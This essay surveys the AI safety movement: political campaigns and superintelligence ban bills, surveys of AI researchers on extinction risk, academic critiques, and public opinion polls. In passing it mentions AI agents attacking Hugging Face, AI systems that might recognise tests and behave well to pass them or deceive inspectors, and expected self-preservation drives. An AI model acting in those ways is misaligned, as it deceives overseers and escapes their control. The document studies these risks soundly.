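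The industry's allies also pay to influence opinion. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Such committees must name their donors, but a donor can stay hidden by giving through a non-profit. AI companies also have financial ties to the press. The Washington Post, which first published the article with ControlAI's viewing figures, disclosed there that it has a content partnership with OpenAI. Creators should give viewers the same information about their funding whether an AI company pays them to praise its products or ControlAI pays them to warn about AI.

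### Leicht's case against a movement

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht made the fullest case against this kind of campaigning in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published about two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He argues that people join a movement because of a vague idea and a few specific demands, and judge its leaders by whether they stick to those demands. But AI policy has to change as the technology does. A movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level, or a limit of 10²⁵ operations on training, would have been defending an unworkable policy by 2025, and any leader who proposed a better one would have looked like a traitor.

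Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether fewer people die, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction from AI has fallen. Some apparent victories might even increase it, for instance if companies stopped releasing their most advanced models but kept using them internally.

Leicht therefore expects other causes to take over the movement. He thinks technical arguments about loss of control will persuade few people to join, so organisers will have to appeal to anger about jobs, inequality or the environment. Those grievances are easier to act on, and he expects the movement's demands to shift gradually towards them.

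Leicht also thinks that organising support makes it less valuable. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. He thinks senators did so because they believed the opposition to the ban was genuine. If AI safety donors had built that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as astroturfing, a paid campaign passed off as a spontaneous one. Officials might then dismiss unpaid opposition too. He prefers small groups that speak for particular people, such as artists, workers or the young, and points to Encode, a youth organisation that has combined AI safety with laws against child abuse material.

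Leicht's astroturfing argument is his best, because it holds even if the campaigners are honest. Sacks and Andreessen have since made the accusation he predicted. But avoiding a movement would not have protected anyone from it, since Leicht acknowledged that officials were already watching AI safety donors when he wrote. Paying for several small groups could also look more deceptive than paying for one openly named campaign, if the same few donors were behind all of them.

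### Extinction alone, or alongside other grievances

Leicht's opponents think that private influence has been tried and has failed. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will inevitably deal with AI, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. He doubts that persuasion alone can match the industry's money, so he thinks the movement needs allies who can bring votes. Insiders did win rules for testing and transparency, so it is too sweeping to say that their work has failed, but they did not slow the race.

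Potential allies will want a say in what the movement asks for. Transformer gives the example of an imaginary family in Ohio. The father worries about AI at his office, a company is building a data centre behind the school, the teenager spends hours with ChatGPT, and the older daughter wants to drop out of college and work in construction. John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs a group warning about extinction, wants advocates to approach people like these through the problems they already have. The article concludes that AI safety advocates may have to give up some control of their story to win them over.

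Sherman's career illustrates one of Leicht's fears. The Center for AI Safety hired him to engage with the public, then parted with him about two weeks later, after podcast clips emerged in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. The remark put at risk the credibility that a careful organisation had spent years building. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down.

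ControlAI rejects both Leicht's and Sherman's advice. It wants mass awareness, but only of the risk of extinction. Miotti and colleagues think a public that vaguely dislikes AI would settle for half-measures, because only people who believe their survival is at stake would accept the sacrifices a ban would require. They cite the environmental movement as a warning, arguing that it ended up opposing nuclear power, which would have helped with climate change, because it welcomed everyone who felt warmly about nature.

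*$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* assumes that a campaign against extinction has few natural enemies, since almost nobody wants to die. It therefore estimates about a 10% chance of winning a ban on that budget, which is far less than the sums spent on American fights over abortion or marijuana. These odds come mostly from "gut feeling", according to a footnote. One reader of the copy on LessWrong voted it down for putting such a number in the headline, then relented when the title changed.

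The assumption that the campaign would have few enemies is a bigger problem than the number. AI companies and their investors don't want extinction either, but many of them think it unlikely and expect a ban to cost them a lot of money, so they have good reason to fight, as Leading the Future's budget shows. The campaign needs the money to convince people that the danger is real, and it would have few enemies only after it had done that.

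### The bans that reached lawmakers

In September 2026, British and American legislators introduced bills to ban superintelligence. ControlAI drafted the British bill. It had also shared a draft with congressional offices of both parties. But the American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes considerably further than the ban Miotti describes, which would let other AI development continue.

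| | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced by | Alex Sobel, a Labour MP | Sanders and Casar |
| What it bans | AI that can seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the authorities | AI that surpasses people in most fields, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Effect on less advanced AI | Government monitors and restricts "precursors" | No training or modification of systems above 10²⁵ operations until a new department has staff and safety rules |
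| Penalties and powers | Government must seek an international ban | Up to 20 years in prison for some reckless breaches |

The American bill is good evidence for Leicht's claim about policy. It uses the threshold he had called unworkable a year earlier, which Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 exceeded in 2023. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* notes that the head of the new department would adjust the figure every year, which partly answers his objection. Until the first adjustment, however, companies could not even fine-tune models that people use today. In the libertarian magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) goes further and argues that existing AI, as the bill's sponsors describe it, already has the traits the bill would ban outright.

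The British bill is narrower but has a different weakness. It defines superintelligence by what a system can do, which a company may not know until it has built the system. The bill would therefore have to rely mostly on its rules on precursors.

Leicht was less accurate about capture, his fear that popular grievances would push out the concern about extinction. Sanders, the best-known populist in the Senate, made that concern central. On 2 December, before a Senate speech demanding a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, he wrote on X that AI threatened "our economy, our society and the future of humanity", according to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026). He had met Yudkowsky and Soares in February. Sherman and McCoy had hoped a coalition would work this way, raising extinction alongside the grievances voters already had.

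Voters mostly acted on those other grievances. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes) reports that American communities voted on about 45 measures concerning data centres in the November midterm elections and passed about 33 restrictive ones. The main complaints were electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. A town with all three complaints may still be content for the company to build elsewhere. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. This result gives politicians a strong reason to act on AI, but the question combined AI with data centres, so the poll doesn't show how many of those voters want to ban superintelligence.

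The party politics differ between the two countries. Sobel's bill has cross-party support, and an earlier amendment to let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency had Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru sponsors. The American ban comes from leading progressives, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, quoted Sanders urging candidates to start talking about it. Conservatives such as Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck have endorsed a ban in open letters. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, also cites Vice President J.D. Vance, who told companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". These statements do not commit any Republican legislator to vote for Sanders's bill.

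Those votes matter because Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, have too few seats to override a veto. Even if every Democrat voted for the ban, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump's administration has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models, so he would be very unlikely to sign a law that stops companies training them. Both American bills are still in committee.

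In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Asking for a ban is a much stronger commitment than signing ControlAI's statement, so the letter is a better measure of the group's progress in Parliament. But as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* points out, private members' bills rarely become law without the government's help. Ministers also rejected a "kill switch" for AI emergencies.

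In 2005 Friends of the Earth began the Big Ask, the British campaign that lgonza and the co-author regard as the gold standard. It called for a binding climate law. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined the coalition, and 412 MPs signed a motion in support. The government announced a bill within 18 months, and it became law in 2008. The comparison favours McCoy over Leicht, because the campaign used broad public pressure to win a specific and demanding law without losing sight of its purpose. But most politicians already accepted that climate change was real, an advantage that ControlAI appears to lack and that no video budget can quickly buy.

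## How AI researchers have responded

ControlAI tells politicians that leading AI scientists fear human extinction. That is true of Hinton and Bengio, but their views are little evidence of what thousands of less famous researchers think. In the largest recent survey to ask for a probability, about half of respondents put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10% or more. But very few researchers call this their main worry, and they are evenly split over whether AI should develop faster or slower.

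### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who wrote the 2022 essay on slowing down AI, has led four surveys of AI researchers since 2016. For the 2023 round, her group emailed everyone it could reach who had published at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 who replied.

One question was what probability respondents put on future AI advances causing human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Kestin and Soares adapted the question for their Harvard audience, whose mean answer before the talk was about three times as high.

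AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The table compares the two rounds. The later figures come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 2,778 | 2,052, of which 1,580 entered the analysis |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median chance of extinction or similar | 5% | 10% |
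| Mean chance of extinction or similar | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which machines are 50% likely to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |

The doubled median overstates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few answers change. Across all versions of the question, 51% of respondents in the later round gave at least 10%, so slightly fewer such answers would have lowered the median. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

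Researchers who accept that the risk is real disagree about what to do. AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%. Far more respondents (72%) wanted to increase safety research.

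These answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they predate OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face. Some researchers have since become more alarmed. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). The AI Impacts sample also probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" only partly make up for this.

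### Wording and non-response

Small changes in wording can move researchers' forecasts by decades. In the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, respondents forecast that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the survey asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they forecast 2098. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents don't have a settled forecast.

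The extinction answers depend less on wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each respondent in 2023 received one of three versions of the question at random, and the medians were all 5% or 10%. Everyone also gave probabilities for five long-run outcomes of highly capable AI, which ranged from good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was again 5%, but the mean was 9% instead of 16.2%, so the median is safer to quote.

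Non-response is a bigger problem, because at least 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in each round did not reply. Thomas Dietterich, a senior figure in machine learning, declined to take part and objected to the survey's framing, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics also declined, the results would exaggerate the profession's concern.

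AI Impacts gives several reasons to think this effect is small. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", the group paid participants, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so that figure can't be due to committed believers in AI risk.

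Even if the survey strongly overrepresented worried researchers, many in the profession would still be concerned. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely as everyone else to answer the 2024 survey, their true share of the profession would be about 34% instead of 51%. Other biases could work in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

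The estimates may still be inaccurate. Researchers know how to build AI systems, but not necessarily how a civilisation would cope with them, and those who had hardly considered the subject were presumably guessing. AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are rough but argues, correctly, that they refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

### Other surveys from 2024 to 2026

A team at University College London (UCL) reached very different findings with an even larger sample. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, conducted in the summer of 2024 (Tech Brew, 2025). Of the respondents, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% saw more risks. Only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, and it was not among the top ten worries,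 according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*.

AI Impacts considers its own method better. It says the UCL survey had a response rate of only 4% and selected its population in a way that outsiders can't check. AI Impacts is defending its own work, but a lower response rate leaves more room for bias.

The two surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. AI Impacts' respondents ranked the dangers similarly. In its 2024 round, 83% said false information, such as deepfakes, warranted substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with the wrong goals.

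*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They thought that, under business as usual, 18 of the 24 each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The world would recover from a loss of $100 billion, so these figures are little evidence about the risk of extinction, although they sound much worse than the AI Impacts result.

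The most recent poll is also the weakest. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers in the first nine days of October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report, almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years, yet nearly half expected AI's long-run effect to be good. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) appears to cover the same poll, but puts the share who would slow or stop frontier development at more than half. These results may reflect the alarming news of the summer, but the poll is too small to establish that the profession has changed its mind.

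### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Advocates often suspect that researchers dismiss the danger because they have never studied the case for it. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and about 20 LinkedIn contacts. About 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship on AI risk that also funded the survey.

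Respondents rated nine statements, which Field based on objections that AI experts had raised in earlier interviews. He found that the answers formed two clusters:

- People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that warnings of catastrophe are overstated, and that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. They also wanted more capable AI sooner.
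- People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to think that advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. They were more likely to work on safety.

Many respondents held beliefs from both clusters. In Field's summary, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (his detailed results give 77%). But 43% thought that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a risk can deserve attention and still be smaller than its loudest advocates claim. The 78% therefore supported taking the subject seriously, but did not necessarily expect a disaster.

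Field also asked how well people knew four ideas from alignment research. He found that 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field wrote in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which overstates how unfamiliar the idea was.

People who knew alignment terms such as scalable oversight, which Yudkowsky and Irving debated, were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

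His evidence for this is thin. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so concern may lead to familiarity instead of the other way round. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was also weak, at 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. And people can know an idea without knowing its name. Half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, though far fewer knew alignment researchers' term for the reasoning behind it.

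Field's own experiment counts somewhat against his explanation. He randomly gave each person one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have increased people's concern more than the article did. Field found no significant difference. However, only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per reading, so he could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading is also a weak test of how much a good explanation can change people's views.

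The small sample limits the other results too. Even if Field had drawn his 111 people at random, the 21% could be off by about eight points either way. His sample included at most ten safety researchers, and the 15% who thought they could always switch off an AI were three or four people. The survey is a useful source of ideas about why experts disagree, but testing those ideas would require repeating it with many more people.

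### Claims that nobody can test

Researchers who know the arguments can still reject them for lack of evidence, as some reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book did. One of Field's respondents dismissed the assigned reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". In a 2015 interview, the computer scientist Michael Littman compared work on the safety of human-level AI to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars.

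Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collect and answer such objections. They point out that AI systems already exist and act in the world. They also argue that it can be possible to prepare for something that is hard to predict, and that waiting for clear evidence is like buying a fire extinguisher once the house is burning. Their survey is less helpful as a guide to what sceptics think, because it sorts sceptical arguments by the mistake each supposedly makes, and so assumes from the start that they are wrong.

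The fire extinguisher analogy is a good argument for research and for precautions that require little sacrifice. People buy extinguishers without being sure of a fire partly because extinguishers are cheap, so the analogy is a weaker argument for a worldwide ban. Advocates need more evidence when they ask others to give up more.

Part of the difficulty of alignment research, Navaie (2026) explains in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, is that most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, while alignment researchers have to show that it will never do something, even under pressure. They can't provoke the worst failure to see what happens. A system might also recognise a test and behave well to pass it, so Navaie warns that an apparent pass may be a sign of deception.

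That last step is open to the objection that Mechanize's founders made to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that no observation could count against the theory. Advocates can avoid this by saying in advance which results would reassure them, and by letting outsiders run the tests. Alignment researchers don't seem to have done much outside testing so far. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its main claim. Ten papers is a very small sample, and Navaie did the coding alone, but the result suggests that such checks are uncommon.

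### Ordinary safety engineering

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) object in *AI Safety for Everyone* that the movement has given the public a distorted idea of what AI safety is. Engineers made aircraft and medicines safer long before anyone worried about superintelligence, and many AI researchers work in the same tradition. *AI Safety for Everyone* reviews 383 papers on AI safety, nearly all from before November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system fail. Others dealt with monitoring, deliberate attacks, and robots or programs that take dangerous actions while they learn.

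Some AI researchers think that tying AI safety to extinction has three drawbacks. It may drive away researchers who care about safety but doubt forecasts of extinction. It may lead the public to think that safety work concerns only extreme scenarios. It may also lead people who reject those scenarios to resist useful safety measures. These dangers are plausible, but a review of published papers can't show how often they happen.

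The review also leaves out much of the movement's own work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched mainly for peer-reviewed papers and, as they acknowledge, did not cover LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers publish. Their results show that ordinary safety research is large and varied, but because of this gap they can't show how it compares in size with research on extinction.

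The movement replies that ordinary methods are necessary but not sufficient. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy say that many technical problems matter for both present and future systems, so nobody has to choose between them. But ordinary engineering depends on learning from accidents, and faulty equipment doesn't try to deceive inspectors, as a future AI system might. Whether these differences matter depends on how capable and deceptive future systems become, and the movement and the proponents of "AI as Normal Technology" disagree about that. Until this is settled, both groups have good reason to want standards of proof as strict as those in aviation.

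### A closed community with shared funders

Social scientists have studied the movement as a community as well as a set of arguments. The best-known example is a 2023 ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) summarises it as describing an "epistemic community", a network of people who share commitments, methods and ideas about what counts as knowledge. Its members focus on long-term and catastrophic risk, have their own vocabulary and canon, draw on overlapping sources of money, and developed their field mostly outside universities. Ahmed and colleagues also point out that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it.

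Open Philanthropy funded the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk and helped recruit for it, and the Cambridge fellowship did the same for Field's survey. Field treats experts' unfamiliarity with "instrumental convergence" as a gap in their knowledge, but it could equally show that the alignment community discusses the idea mostly among its own members.

Shared funders can affect which questions people ask and which answers get rechecked, though they don't make a result false. AI Impacts replies that money for its surveys has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money is paid to respondents to reduce bias. The first point is only partly reassuring, because money may be easy to find when funders like the work. Outside replication would be a better safeguard than any statement about motives.

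The movement's strongest reply is that people outside it share its concern. Hinton and Bengio made their careers outside the movement, and in 2023 researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as the other researchers surveyed. However, outsiders are less worried than insiders. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in the movement gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, compared with 10% among AI researchers in the December 2024 survey. Insiders may know more, or people who are already alarmed may be more likely to join, and the surveys can't distinguish between these explanations.

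### Gebru and Torres on ideology

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further in a 2024 paper, which Silva also summarises. They argue that the movement belongs to a family of ideologies they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These ideologies include plans to enhance human beings and spread minds through space, and the view that shaping the far future is a leading moral priority. Gebru and Torres trace the family to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, partly through ideas about IQ. They think its members imagine that AI will bring either paradise or apocalypse, and that both visions encourage them to build it first.

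Some of the movement's history supports them. MIRI's founders set out to create superintelligence as fast as possible, and people who feared AI helped start OpenAI and Anthropic. But the account fits those companies much better than it fits advocates who want to ban superintelligence. Advocates can also reply that a machine that escaped human control would be just as dangerous even if the first person to warn of it had held repugnant views.

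That reply doesn't address whose suffering counts, which is also part of the critique. Critics have long said that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Silva looked for evidence of this in 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4% and overtook research on ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

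The contrast comes partly from how the categories were defined. A language model sorted each paper into a single category, and its instructions placed discrimination under ethics and loss of control under safety. A paper about racial bias would usually count as ethics, even if its writers considered it safety work. The growth of safety research is harder to explain this way, but it doesn't show that ethics research would otherwise have received the money or attention.

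Silva's most practical example comes from the companies' safety frameworks, which set out the dangers that should make them stop or add protections. Most cover biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but have no threshold for discrimination. Nvidia's is an exception, and refers cases of large-scale unlawful discrimination to an ethics committee. Other companies could add a similar rule without weakening their protections against catastrophe.

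## How the public has responded

In a July 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, published two months earlier, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. YouGov ran the poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter rules on AI. Voters, like the people who signed the statement, could agree with it without thinking extinction likely, and agreeing in an online poll takes little effort.

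### Agreeing, worrying and acting

Pollsters can find that many people agree with an alarming statement about AI but few raise the worry themselves or would do anything about it. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 American adults and found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would end the human race. But when researchers asked Americans that year to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, only about 4% chose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war. The same researchers estimated that 72% worried little or not at all about AI.

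The word "concerned" explains some of the difference. A person can be concerned about extinction because it seems likely or because it would be terrible, and YouGov's question doesn't separate the two. People also readily accept strange possibilities when a pollster lists them. When YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction, 44% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 25% thought the same of an alien invasion.

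People rarely put AI near the top when they rank society's problems. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Trippenbach and Scala work at Seismic, which wants to mobilise the public on AI.

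Action is rarer still, at least on extinction. The London march of February 2026 had 300 people at its peak. By that spring, more than 800 local groups in 49 US states were organising against data centres. The comparison exaggerates the difference in how strongly people feel, because a town council can refuse a data centre but can't stop superintelligence, and people are more likely to turn up when they can see what they might win.

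### Repeated polls since 2021

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan institute, asks Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to TechSpot (2026), but the whole increase had happened by the summer of 2023, when Pew also found 52%. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), Pew's report on a survey of 5,023 adults, put the share at 50%.

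In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

| Pollster | Sponsor | Answer counted | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Pew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 52% (2023), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) |
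| Gallup | Bentley University, with Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| YouGov | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023) |

Fear of extinction also seems to have eased after 2023. YouGov's figure was slightly lower that November, and a survey with the same wording a year later found 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. Around the end of 2023, Ipsos' *Some of Americans' concerns about AI are waning* suggested that people were getting used to AI tools. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because Gallup found that Americans' self-reported knowledge of AI kept growing until 2026 while their opinion of it worsened.

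Young adults' views have changed most. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, the share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Many worry about work. Pew found that the share of under-30s who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 63% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026). Someone who fears unemployment may never have considered the risk of extinction, so advocates can't count all of this concern as support.

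Comparisons between pollsters are less reliable than comparisons within one survey series. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) found slightly more excitement than concern, the reverse of Pew's result in the same year. Different answer options or a different panel of respondents could explain the discrepancy.

### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters surveyed Americans in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the investigations of the Hugging Face attack. Public First, a London research firm, questioned 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together they make up 63%, which The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes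 as "about two-thirds".

The 17% would be about 45 million American adults, all more pessimistic than the typical leading figure in the alignment movement. Yet PauseAI gained only 681 volunteers in the week Coxon resigned. Most of the 45 million were probably expressing alarm or dislike rather than a forecast that guides how they live.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This is 27 points higher than the level of concern in YouGov's April 2023 poll, but the results aren't directly comparable because YouGov asked about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race", which is a much stronger claim.

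Quinnipiac found that 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same pattern in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults conducted for the network. These results are awkward for the alignment movement because solving alignment would not prevent deliberate misuse.

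Support for stopping AI depended on the choices offered. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose stopping powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most think the United States must develop it faster than China. Somebody who wants AI to slow down might choose "pause" when the only alternative is to continue. The polls suggest that most voters would accept slower progress, but not that most want Yudkowsky's moratorium.

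The same polls differ on how partisan the subject has become. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll for The Economist, found that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. But CBS News found that views didn't closely follow party, and in Politico's poll 17% on each side thought destruction was almost certain. The parties may differ more over how serious the risks are than over whether they exist.

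### The claimed fall from 67% to 36%

According to a 2026 post on the EA Forum, the Seismic Foundation found that public concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. If so, the public became less worried while advocates were spending more on publicity. The post used the figure to argue that campaigners should stop making extinction their lead argument.

Seismic's accounts don't support a fall from 67% to 36%. It did its fieldwork in June 2025, so a figure from two years earlier would have to come from another survey. Seismic Foundation's press release, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), lists the main findings and doesn't mention a fall. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same Seismic report when they write that concern about loss of control is "holding steady" at around 60%. Without evidence that the two figures came from the same question and comparable samples,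 the difference between them doesn't show that opinion changed.

Wording alone could produce large gaps between poll results. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85% of 1,509 American adults surveyed in the summer of 2025 were concerned about losing that oversight. Respondents could choose between three degrees of concern but only one way of being unconcerned. Without those who answered "somewhat concerned", the figure is 58%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that year, covered by Futurism, 67% expected AI to have consequences beyond human control.

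The dip in YouGov's results is better documented and may be why the larger claim sounded plausible. But the dip was about ten percentage points, and by 2026 concern among liberals was well above where it had started.

### Tests of messages and messengers

Seismic's staff and their colleagues also tested which warnings would make people act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition. They repeated this 15 times.

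Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk scored worst or second-worst among most groups, but it ranked fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the ranking is probably reliable for these messages. But the method measures only relative preference, so the theme that came last might still persuade many people. Each theme also had only three messages, which is a small sample. One odd line about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average, so a better or worse line about extinction could have changed that theme's score too.

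In March 2026, protest researchers at Social Change Lab ran a preregistered trial that randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation. The index ranks the harms but doesn't show how many extra signatures each one produced, which a campaign would need to know.

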